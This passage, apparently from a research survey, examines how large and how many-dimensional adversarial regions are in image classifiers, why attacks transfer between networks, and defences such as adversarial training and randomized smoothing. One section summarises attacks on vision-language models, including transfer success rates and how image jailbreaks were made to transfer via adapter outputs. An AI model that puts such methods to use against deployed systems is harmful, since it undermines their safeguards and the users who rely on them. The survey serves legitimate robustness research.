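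| Adversarial, 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

At the usual perturbation limit of 0.5, every photograph had at least ten perpendicular directions that fooled the ordinary network. With the adversarially trained network, only four photographs had that many.

These numbers don't fit a single flat boundary. To allow ten perpendicular directions of length 0.25, the boundary would have to be within 0.25/√10, or 0.079, of a photograph. If 89 photographs were that close, an attack of length 0.1 should fool at least 89, but it fooled 46. Several flat boundaries could allow more directions, since the network can give nine different wrong answers. But a search that always takes the shortest remaining route would find at most nine directions, because anything perpendicular to all nine routes runs parallel to every boundary. Finding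 50 suggests that the boundary bends around the photograph. An imperfect search could also produce extra directions, because if the first perturbation misses the shortest route, later ones can still use part of it.

The curvature measurements suggest that the boundary bends somewhat. The team replaced the networks' ReLUs with a smooth alternative, because calculating curvature requires second derivatives, and measured curvature at ten boundary points around each of 50 photographs. At every point, the boundary curved inwards, towards the photograph, in some directions and outwards in others. In the ordinary network, it curved outwards on average. The boundary between a photograph and its adversarial examples also curved more than the boundary between two photographs.

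To explore the space between the 50 directions, they searched for the boundary along random combinations of them. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. They take this as evidence that the boundary stays close throughout a large connected region, rather than only in isolated pockets or sharp spikes.

Two things weaken that conclusion. First, a flat boundary would also produce slow growth. In a k-dimensional space that includes the shortest route to the boundary, a typical move towards it has to be about √k times as long as the shortest one, and √k grows more slowly than k. Second, the averages leave out all directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, which were up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the robust one. The boundary is therefore close in many combinations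 of the 50 directions but not in all of them.

Results for the larger WideResNet-70-16 were similar. On MNIST, however, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. The 2017 average was higher, at 44, but the networks and search methods differ. When the team allowed a perturbation length of 2 on an ordinary digit network, only about half of the digits had at least three fooling directions.

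### Attacks confined to a few dimensions

Another way to measure a region is to restrict the attacker to a random subset of dimensions and find how small that subset can be before attacks fail. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) did this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they chose a random d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space and ran projected gradient descent inside it.

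They found that the success rate depends on the budget and the dimensions through a single number. For a Euclidean budget that number is

ε × √(d/n),

and for a maximum-norm budget it is ε × d/n. An attacker who can use only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the Euclidean budget to succeed equally often, or a hundred times the maximum-norm budget. When they plotted success against this number, the curves for different values of d fell almost exactly on top of one another.

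A flat boundary gives the same formula. For a Euclidean budget, this is the same √(n/d) lengthening that a flat boundary produces when attacks have to stay on the data manifold. Godfrey and colleagues see this as support for the view that adversarial examples come from near-linear behaviour in high dimensions. They also compared their curves with the theory of Shafahi and colleagues, which would suggest no dependence on d for either kind of budget. They do not conclude that the theory is wrong, because its formula is a bound that may be far from the true value.

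They also report that success fell significantly only when d/n dropped below about 10%. By their own formula, the point at which success falls depends on the budget, so an attacker with far more budget than needed can lose most of the dimensions before the loss shows. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples fill most of the available directions. The experiment does establish that attackers don't need a special set of pixels, since almost any random tenth of them will do if the budget is large enough.

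*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) starts from an attack called SimBA, which uses only a network's outputs and tries changes one coordinate at a time. On ImageNet it succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates, or roughly 1%. If the network's decision boundary were flat, the shortest adversarial perturbation limited to a random 1% of coordinates would be about ten times as long as the shortest one overall. The shortest one overall is so small that a perturbation ten times as long can still be hard to see.

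They prove lower bounds on how many inputs an attacker can get misclassified by changing them only within a given subspace. In one example, the data are normally distributed in n dimensions, and a flat boundary through the centre divides them into two classes. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has a length of 100. An attacker limited to moves of length 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace can still push about 68% of one class across the boundary.

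The proofs for neural networks cover only networks whose inner weights stay at or near their random starting values. But in experiments, the limits held for fully trained networks too, including one that told handwritten 0s from 8s. Dohmatob and colleagues found that a well-chosen subspace can be much smaller than a random one. The gradients at 1,000 different inputs strongly shared one direction, and the share of new inputs fooled by moving them along it rose quickly with the budget.

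Both studies show that the decision boundary is close enough for an attacker to reach even when most of the perturbation doesn't move the input toward it. Neither shows that an adversarial region has many dimensions of its own. Even a single flat boundary lets an attacker succeed in almost every random subspace, because almost every such subspace contains a direction that points partly toward the boundary.

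### Noise around adversarial images

The extent of an adversarial region is easier to test, because it only requires disturbing an adversarial example and checking whether it still fools the network. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to original and adversarial images. They concluded that many adversarial images lie in "relatively dense regions" of image space rather than at isolated points.

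For a network trained on ImageNet, normally distributed noise changed fewer labels than noise modelled on real adversarial perturbations, which included more extreme values. How solid a region looks can therefore depend on the noise used to test it.

These results fit the linear account's prediction that most neighbours of an adversarial example share its wrong label. But Tabacof and Valle doubted that linearity was the whole explanation. On handwritten digits, logistic regression was no easier to fool than a deep convolutional network, even though it is more linear.

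Noise tests that start from an adversarial example are good evidence that adversarial regions are larger than single points, but they can't show how much of the space around the original image those regions fill. As in the linear model, the original and the adversarial example can both keep their classifications under noise much larger than the distance between them.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

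Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to measure the dimension around a single adversarial example. Their method uses the fact that the number of evenly spread points within a distance r of a centre grows as r² on a flat sheet and as r³ in a room. If F(r) is the share of data within distance r, the local dimension is

r × F′(r) / F(r),

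where F′ is the rate at which F grows. To estimate it, they take the distances r₁ to r_k from the example to its k nearest neighbours and calculate

−1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k)).

The estimate is low if the neighbours are at very different distances and high if they are all at nearly the same distance. The team calculated it at every layer of a network, typically using the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 images. Adversarial examples had significantly higher values than ordinary images, especially in the deeper layers. The team argued that this is because an adversarial example lies in a region with many more dimensions than the data.

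However, the neighbours in this calculation are ordinary images, not other adversarial examples. The estimate therefore depends on the distances from the adversarial example to the data, and a high value may only mean that the example lies some way off the data. Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet and a point hovers one unit above it. If its 20 nearest neighbours are spread over a disc of radius 0.3 directly below, they are all between 1 and 1.05 units away. The formula then gives a local dimension of about 50, compared with about 2 for a point on the sheet, although the whole space has only three dimensions.

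Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, showed that the measure is also unreliable for telling adversarial examples from ordinary ones. They trained detectors based on it and varied the attack's confidence setting, which controls how strongly the network must favor the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained and tested on the same standard attack and setting caught 89% of adversarial examples at the lowest setting but only 40% at the highest. For another attack, the detection rate was 43% even at the lowest setting. Training on a mixture of confidence settings made the detectors worse, and none then caught more than 45%.

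They also tested the detector on adversarial examples made on a different network. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 1% and 23% of these, but the 1% figure overstates the detector's failure, because the target network still classified 96% of those altered images correctly and there was little to catch. The MNIST result is more convincing. At the highest confidence setting, one attack fooled the target network on 98% of digits, and the detector caught only 31%.

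The measure depends heavily on an attack's confidence setting, which would be odd if it reflected the dimension of adversarial regions. It is still somewhat informative, since even the weakened detectors usually ranked adversarial examples above others. But Lu and colleagues give good reason not to read its values as the dimension of the region an attacker has reached.

### Many directions and almost no volume

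The count of directions and the share of volume can differ enormously for the same boundary. Suppose a flat wall lies 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 image and the budget is 1. The rule of Tramèr and colleagues allows (1/0.2)², or 25, perpendicular perturbations that reach the wall. For random perturbations, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proves that the chance of crossing a flat wall is at most

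½ × (1 − D²/ε²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At a billion random perturbations a second, finding one that succeeds would take about 100 billion years on average.

The angles of the perturbations explain how both figures can be right. Each of the 25 perturbations is about 78 degrees away from the shortest route to the decision boundary, so it runs mostly sideways and only just reaches the boundary at full length. A random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions is typically within about one degree of a right angle to that route, and almost never as close to it as 78 degrees. But an attacker who knows the gradient can easily choose 25 perturbations at that angle, all at right angles to one another.

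Within the 25-dimensional space that these perturbations span, about one in six random directions reaches the adversarial region. The region therefore looks substantial when samples are drawn from that span, as Tramèr and colleagues did, but almost non-existent when they are drawn from the whole input space.

For a flat wall with room for k perpendicular fooling directions, the chance that a random perturbation of the same length succeeds is approximately

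Φ(−√(n/k)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. What matters is the number of directions as a share of all dimensions. A digit with 44 fooling directions out of 784 would yield to about one random perturbation in 80,000, and a digit with 200 would yield to about one in 42. For a CIFAR-10 image to yield to one in a thousand, it would need about 320 directions. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the wall at 0.2 would still allow 25 directions, but the chance of hitting it at random would be less than one in 10¹³³⁰.

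Sutton and colleagues, who proved the limit on random perturbations, also tested random noise on networks they trained to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. An attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. For each of those images, the researchers tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network. The first three rows are medians over pairs of classes.

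| Images | Radius 2 times the attack | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Random noise twice as long as the attack would therefore miss nearly all of the vulnerable images, and noise five times as long would miss most of them. Noise ten times as long found errors on a substantial share of the smaller images but on very few ImageNet photographs, which fits the prediction that random search rarely finds these regions in high dimensions. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* also describes an exception, where random noise continues to find errors because the distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

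The results also show that the flat-wall calculation underestimates volume. On CIFAR-10, it gives a random perturbation ten times the attack's length at most a one in ten million chance of fooling the network. With 2,000 tries per image, at least one should therefore succeed on no more than 0.02% of images, but the measured figure was 41%. At five times the attack's length, no tries should succeed.

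The attack may have missed the nearest error, since the team recorded the smallest successful step in only one direction. If the true distance were about 60% of what they recorded, an image would have an even chance of at least one success in 2,000 tries at ten times the length. Ford and colleagues, who searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, found distances close to those predicted for a flat boundary. Alternatively, bends in the boundary, or the boundaries of other parts of the same class region, may bring more of the region within reach of noise.

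Researchers can also estimate very small volumes without waiting for a random sample to land in them. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapted multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The method starts with random perturbations and scores each by how close it comes to fooling the network. It keeps those that score above a cut-off, makes slightly varied copies of them, discards any copies that score below the cut-off, then raises the cut-off and repeats. If a tenth of the perturbations survive each round, the probability after 28 rounds is one in 10²⁸.

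This probability gives more information than a yes-or-no test. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that it is zero if there is no adversarial example to draw, and otherwise it measures how likely one is to turn up. A result of zero from the sampler is less certain, because the sampler may have missed a region that exists. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same probability to define robustness. A perturbation succeeds if any wrong class scores at least as high as the correct class, and robustness is the chance that a random perturbation fails.

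A network can score nearly perfectly under that definition even if an attacker can fool it on every image. In the example with the wall at 0.2, the network's robustness to random perturbations of length 1 would differ from 100% only in the 26th decimal place, but its robust accuracy would be zero.

### A verdict for each meaning of "large"

The evidence is strongest for the claim that adversarial regions lie close to the original photographs. Of the 100 photographs that Paiton and colleagues tested, 98 had an image within a distance of 0.25 (half the usual perturbation budget) that the ordinary network got wrong. Attacks can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true number is at least 98.

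The noise tests, cross-section plots and searches between perpendicular directions all show that adversarial regions are also sizable, rather than isolated specks. Between those directions, the boundary is closer to the photograph in some places than in others, so the errors don't form a solid block around it.

Fifty directions is many more than the one or two that an isolated flaw might suggest, but less than 2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Fifty is also only a minimum, and nobody has counted far enough to find the total. The figure of about 3,060 dimensions from Salvatore and colleagues describes whole class regions, sampled from static, so it doesn't give the total for adversarial regions.

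The adversarial regions around a correctly classified photograph have a tiny volume at the perturbation budgets attackers normally use. They are larger than a flat decision boundary would imply, and random perturbations many times longer than the shortest attack sometimes land in them. The inputs within the usual budget of any one photograph make up a negligible share of all input space, however the network classifies them. Counts of labels on random images suggest that the volume of a whole class region varies enormously from class to class.

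## Whether the vulnerability comes from the data or from the network

If adversarial examples come from fragile patterns in the data, networks trained on the same photographs should be weak in the same directions, and an untrained network should not be easy to fool. If they come from the way networks are built and initialised, an untrained network should already be easy to fool, and networks with different starting weights should be weak in different directions. The evidence supports one prediction from each explanation, since untrained networks are easy to fool but trained networks share weak directions.

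### Networks that have learned nothing

Several theorists have studied networks whose weights are all random, asking how far an input must move before the output changes sign. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x, they proved that the distance is at most about

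‖x‖ / √d,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input and d is its number of values. With 3,072 values, that is about 1.8% of the input's length, and with 150,528 values it is about 0.26%. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in networks with random weights and one hidden layer that has more neurons than the input has values. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends it to activation functions other than ReLU.

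As with random convolutional networks, the score is small and the gradient is nearly constant around the input. With one hidden layer and an input scaled to length √d, the neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score is typically about 1. The gradient's length is also about 1, and the gradient changes by only about R/√d over a distance R. A step of a few units, tiny compared with √d, therefore changes the sign of the score. Bubeck's team see this as theoretical support for Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation.

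Random networks have no adversarial examples if they are deep enough. The constant in Bartlett and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they prove that a sufficiently deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so its answer hardly ever changes.

These theorems apply to any input, whereas the proofs of Shafahi and colleagues require the data to be spread out. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds even for tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. They consider these the interesting cases, since people classify images without being fooled in this way.

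A network can therefore be vulnerable without having learned anything. Neither feature-based account predicts this result, because a random network has learned neither predictive patterns to rely on nor features that must share directions. But a random network's answers are also useless, and its score is close to zero because nothing has aligned its weights with the image. Training can change that, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, where a linear classifier ended up with no adversarial examples.

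Training on photographs seems to achieve much less. If a CIFAR-10 photograph is at a distance of about 14 from the average photograph, the random-network formula puts the boundary 14/√3072, or about 0.25, from the photograph. In the trained CIFAR-10 network that Shamir and colleagues attacked, the average distance was 0.30. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out constants, but it suggests that ordinary training can make a network accurate without moving its boundary much further from the images than it would be with random weights.

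Daniely and Schacham trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling each image x so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, where d is the number of pixels. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example at a distance of "a few units". All the images had the same number of pixels, so the experiment doesn't test how the distance changes with dimension.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and so are fragile for the same reason as random ones. The large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in trained networks suggest that training removes much of the near-linearity. Melamed and colleagues identified another way for the initial randomness to survive training, which never changes the weights in directions that the images don't use.

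However, random weights alone can't explain transfer. The gradients of two independent random networks are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.018 for an input of d = 3,072 values. A step that flips the first network's answer would change the second network's score by only about 2% as much.

### Boundaries that almost coincide

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different networks are on MNIST. They moved each digit in the direction of an attack on one network and recorded where that network's label changed and where a second network's label changed. The first network's label changed after an average distance of 1.64, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attack that overshoots the first boundary by a fifth will therefore often cross the second one too. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap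 was 0.63.

The models' boundaries were also close together in random directions and along lines towards real digits of another class. Any accurate model has to change its label somewhere between a 3 and a 7, so some agreement between real digits is expected. Accuracy doesn't require models to agree along an adversarial direction, yet logistic regression and a deep network did, despite their different designs. This suggests that the agreement came from the data they shared. However, attacks made for a support vector machine, another simple classifier, led to much larger gaps between boundaries, which Tramèr's team attribute to the way they trained it.

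They also made a perturbation from the data alone. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, scaled it to length 4, and added it to each digit in the direction of the other class.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
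| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A person can still read the shifted digits, though some contain a faint "ghost" of the other digit. The data clearly determine at least one direction in which all four models are weak. But a shift of 4 is large, and the convolutional network still classified three quarters of the shifted digits correctly. The difference between class averages is probably only a small part of what a gradient attack on such a network exploits.

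Another experiment in the same paper shows that the vulnerability doesn't depend only on the data. A linear and a quadratic model both told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The team then changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel predicts the class on its own, so the linear model ignored them, but the quadratic model can multiply the two values and get the class from the sign of the product.

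Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. Changing the sign relation between the two pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and ordinary gradient attacks on the linear model fooled only the linear model. The fragile pattern was in the data, but the type of model determined whether changing that pattern caused errors. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who accept that some features may be learnable only by certain model designs. It is evidence against any claim that the data alone determine the adversarial directions.

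### Networks that differ only in their random seed

If the leftover starting weights described by Melamed and colleagues were the main cause, attacks should rarely transfer between networks that have the same design but different starting weights. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten such networks on CIFAR-10, each to about 95% accuracy. They then made perturbations that each had to get 20 images of one class misclassified as another chosen class. These worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been used to make them.

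That result is evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data rather than the starting weights. It is weaker evidence about faint perturbations of single images, because the perturbations were allowed to be large, and one that must work on 20 images will tend to use patterns common to a whole class.

Gupta and colleagues also perturbed the activations inside the networks instead of the images. These attacks were just as successful on the network they were made for, but they hardly transferred to other networks, except occasionally when the team perturbed the first layer. To see why, suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the second rotates the first one's internal activations at random and adjusts its readout to match. Every change to the image then has the same effect on both. But the same change to the activations affects the second network, on average, only about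 √(2/πH) times as much, where H is the number of activations, and half the time it pushes the answer the other way. For 512 activations, the factor is 0.035.

So the networks respond to the same changes in the image even though they encode images differently. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks share adversarial examples because they learn similar weights. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, so similar weights may explain transfer only on small data sets. The result also fits the superposition account, in which attacks can transfer between networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation.

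### One perturbation for most photographs

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built these from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, taken one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the network's label, they added the smallest change that did, then trimmed the total so that no pixel changed by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255. The resulting perturbations changed the label of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. Even a perturbation built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, worked on over 30% of new ones.

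With pixel values from 0 to 255, a universal perturbation of Euclidean length 2,000 fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of photographs, while random noise of the same length fooled it on 10%. The team estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical photograph. This difference suggests that the boundaries near different photographs face related directions, since otherwise no single perturbation could do much better than random noise.

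The team then computed the shortest attack on many photographs and found that these attacks lie mostly within a small number of dimensions. A random perturbation drawn from the main 100 dimensions fooled the network on 38% of new photographs. If every photograph's nearest boundary were flat, lay at the typical distance and faced a direction within those 100 dimensions, the expected figure would be about 40%.

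This pattern is expected under the linear account, because a linear classifier with two classes has the same weak direction everywhere. A real network has more than one weak direction. For example, five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.1.

These shared directions can arise without coming from the data, since Bubeck and colleagues point out that random ReLU networks have one too. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The first halves add up to a linear function of the image, whose gradient is the same for every image. Moving an input along that gradient, or against it if the input is on the other side of the boundary, changes the network's answer.

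The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that researchers have also computed universal perturbations from trained networks without using any images. The data could still be the cause, because a trained network's weights contain what it learned from its training images.

Universal perturbations also transfer between networks, and the transfer rates help to separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Each row below shows how often a perturbation made for one network changed the labels that this network and five others gave to photographs. VGG-F and CaffeNet have similar designs, as do VGG-16 and VGG-19.

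| Made for | Same network | Similar network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 42.1–48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9–48.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8–63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6–64.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | none tested | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | none tested | 45.5–50.5% |

All six networks were trained on ImageNet, which is the obvious explanation for why even the lowest fooling rate is far above the 10% for random noise on CaffeNet. But the rate rises to over 70% when networks have similar designs, so a sizeable part of the vulnerability depends on how the network is built.

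Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that perturbed photographs mostly receive one of a few "dominant" labels, and they suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. One or two labels also often predominate when networks classify random noise, which fits that idea, although the noise results come from other networks.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are a harder test because attackers can't inspect the commercial ones. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made perturbations using three openly available CLIP models and tried them on ten leading vision-language models. On average, 77.1% of the attacks steered the answer towards a different picture chosen in advance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and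 colleagues (2026) report success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The perturbations also make another company's model describe the chosen picture, so they can't depend only on a quirk of CLIP's weights. They must contain something that separately built models interpret in the same way, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts. This evidence doesn't show whether the shared interpretation comes from the data or the networks, because the models probably learned from overlapping collections of web pages but may also process images in similar ways.

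Transfer rates also depend on the attack. Two earlier methods that used the same three CLIP models succeeded in only 36.2% and 44.0% of Nie and colleagues' tests, so a low rate may mean that the attack was poor, not that the models have different weaknesses. A high rate shows that the models share some weaknesses, but not that they share most of them, since Nakkiran deliberately made adversarial examples that don't transfer.

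Other results point to differences between the models. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of an image that different models weight most heavily. They took the top fifth of image patches for each of two models and divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. The result was between 0.095 and 0.156 for four pairs of models. Two random lists would score about 0.11, so the overlap was little more than chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits how well attacks transfer. Given the success rates above, however, this overlap may be a poor guide to which perturbations fool both models.

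Two earlier teams had failed to transfer image "jailbreaks", which are pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests, from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adapter that many of these models use to convert an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The adapters they examined did this in very different ways, so the effect of a perturbed image on the language model resembles that of a perturbation to its internal activations, which rarely transfers. When the team instead optimised perturbations to the adapter's output, the attacks did transfer.

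The successful attacks of 2026 have a different aim, which may explain the contrast. They change what the picture appears to show, which every model has to represent to describe the picture. A jailbreak has to control what the language model does next, and that may depend more on the details of the individual model.

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which shrinks some directions almost to zero, so information along them is lost. The researchers found that attacks tend to push a model's internal representation of the image into those directions. Of three open models, Qwen2.5-VL had the largest share of such directions and its answers deteriorated most, while Gemma 3 had the smallest share and its answers deteriorated least.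 The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish a cause, and the matrices may suppress those directions because of the data the models were trained on.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The controlled transfer studies compare networks trained on the same data, so they can't show what happens when the data change and the network stays the same. An experiment could vary both the data and the network, using artificial images with a known robust rule, such as Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images.

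Suppose the black or white half gives the right class for only 95% of images, so that a network can gain accuracy by using something else. One training set would also have a faint pattern that predicts the class hidden in the noise, and a second set would have a different pattern, perpendicular to the first. Generating new images at every training step would prevent the networks from memorising mislabelled ones, and so rule out the cause of fragility that Nakkiran demonstrated.

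Researchers would then train networks of several designs on each set, reusing the same starting weights for some of them. The causes predict different patterns of transfer between pairs of networks:

| What the two networks share | If the data are the cause | If the starting weights are the cause | If the design is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set only | Attacks transfer | They don't | They don't |
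| Design and starting weights | They don't | Attacks transfer | Attacks transfer |
| Design only | They don't | They don't | Attacks transfer |

A third training set, with no pattern hidden in the noise half of each image, would serve as a control. If changing only the noise half could still fool a network trained on this set, a predictive pattern there could not be the cause. The size of the change needed would then measure how much fragility the network adds by itself.

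## What large adversarial regions mean for making models robust

The simplest defence, rejecting any image on a list of known adversarial examples, fails because these examples lie in regions where most neighbouring images also fool the network. An attacker with one adversarial CIFAR-10 image can randomly move each of its 3,072 values up or down by one brightness step, which allows about 10^925 variants. If the boundary is flat and the image lies 0.02 beyond it, nearly all the variants still fool the network, because the random steps typically move the image only 0.004 toward or away from the boundary.

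Adding light noise to every incoming image fails for the same reason. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists randomisation and noise removal among the defences that attackers mostly overcame once they designed attacks specifically for them. Other defences only hid the gradient that attackers follow, a failure that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) calls gradient masking. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says researchers wrote hundreds or thousands of papers on defences, while attackers needed essentially one method, gradient descent.

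Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples isn't enough to make a network robust. The network can learn the right label for each example and still have its decision boundary close to the original photograph in other directions. Paiton and colleagues found at least 50 such directions.

### Training on the worst point in the ball

Adversarial training runs a new attack on the network at every training step. Each attack tries to find the worst point in the ball of allowed perturbations, because a network that classifies that point correctly also classifies every other point in the ball correctly.

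Against a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the evidence for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on this perturbation therefore favors a weight only if it adds more evidence than the attack can remove through it. Deep networks have no such formula, so the attack has to search for a damaging perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) searched with ten gradient steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, keeping the total perturbation within 8/255. They estimated that each training step took nine times the usual computation.

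Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from images and flattens them. It is also associated with lower-dimensional class regions and, in some networks, less superposition. But it protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training, so a network trained on small pixel changes may still be fooled by a slight rotation of the picture.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into ordinary errors and errors on inputs that it classifies correctly without an attack but that lie too close to the decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, lets engineers choose how much weight to give each type. Reducing one can increase the other, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built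 a simple data set where this trade-off is unavoidable.

Each input in their data has one strong measurement, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak measurements, each normally distributed with a mean of η in one class and −η in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak measurements and η = 0.03, any one of them alone is almost useless. But their average has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

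An attacker who can change every measurement by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong measurement barely notices a change of 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong measurement, here 0.95.

An attacked input with a correct strong measurement looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class with a wrong one. A classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. These attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the ordinary inputs they match, so each point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only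 the strong measurement scores 95% on both.

Stutz and colleagues object that such attacks don't produce proper adversarial examples. They consider a version with one weak measurement and an input whose strong measurement is already wrong. Once the attacker reverses the weak measurement too, both favour the other class, so the attack has changed the most probable label. The objection is also strong for the 10,000 weak measurements, because together they are more reliable than the strong one. The trade-off is real only if the correct label is the one a person would give, and that person relies on the strong measurement.

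On real data, part of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to be due to the training method. Wang and colleagues picked out the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class could be changed by perturbations within a tenth of the usual size limit. Weakening the training attack on those images alone hardly affected robustness, and a suitable weaker attack improved ordinary accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when training images were scarce, and reduced it only when they were plentiful.

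### A guarantee from heavy noise

Robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that no attack can break. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

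R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also describes:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

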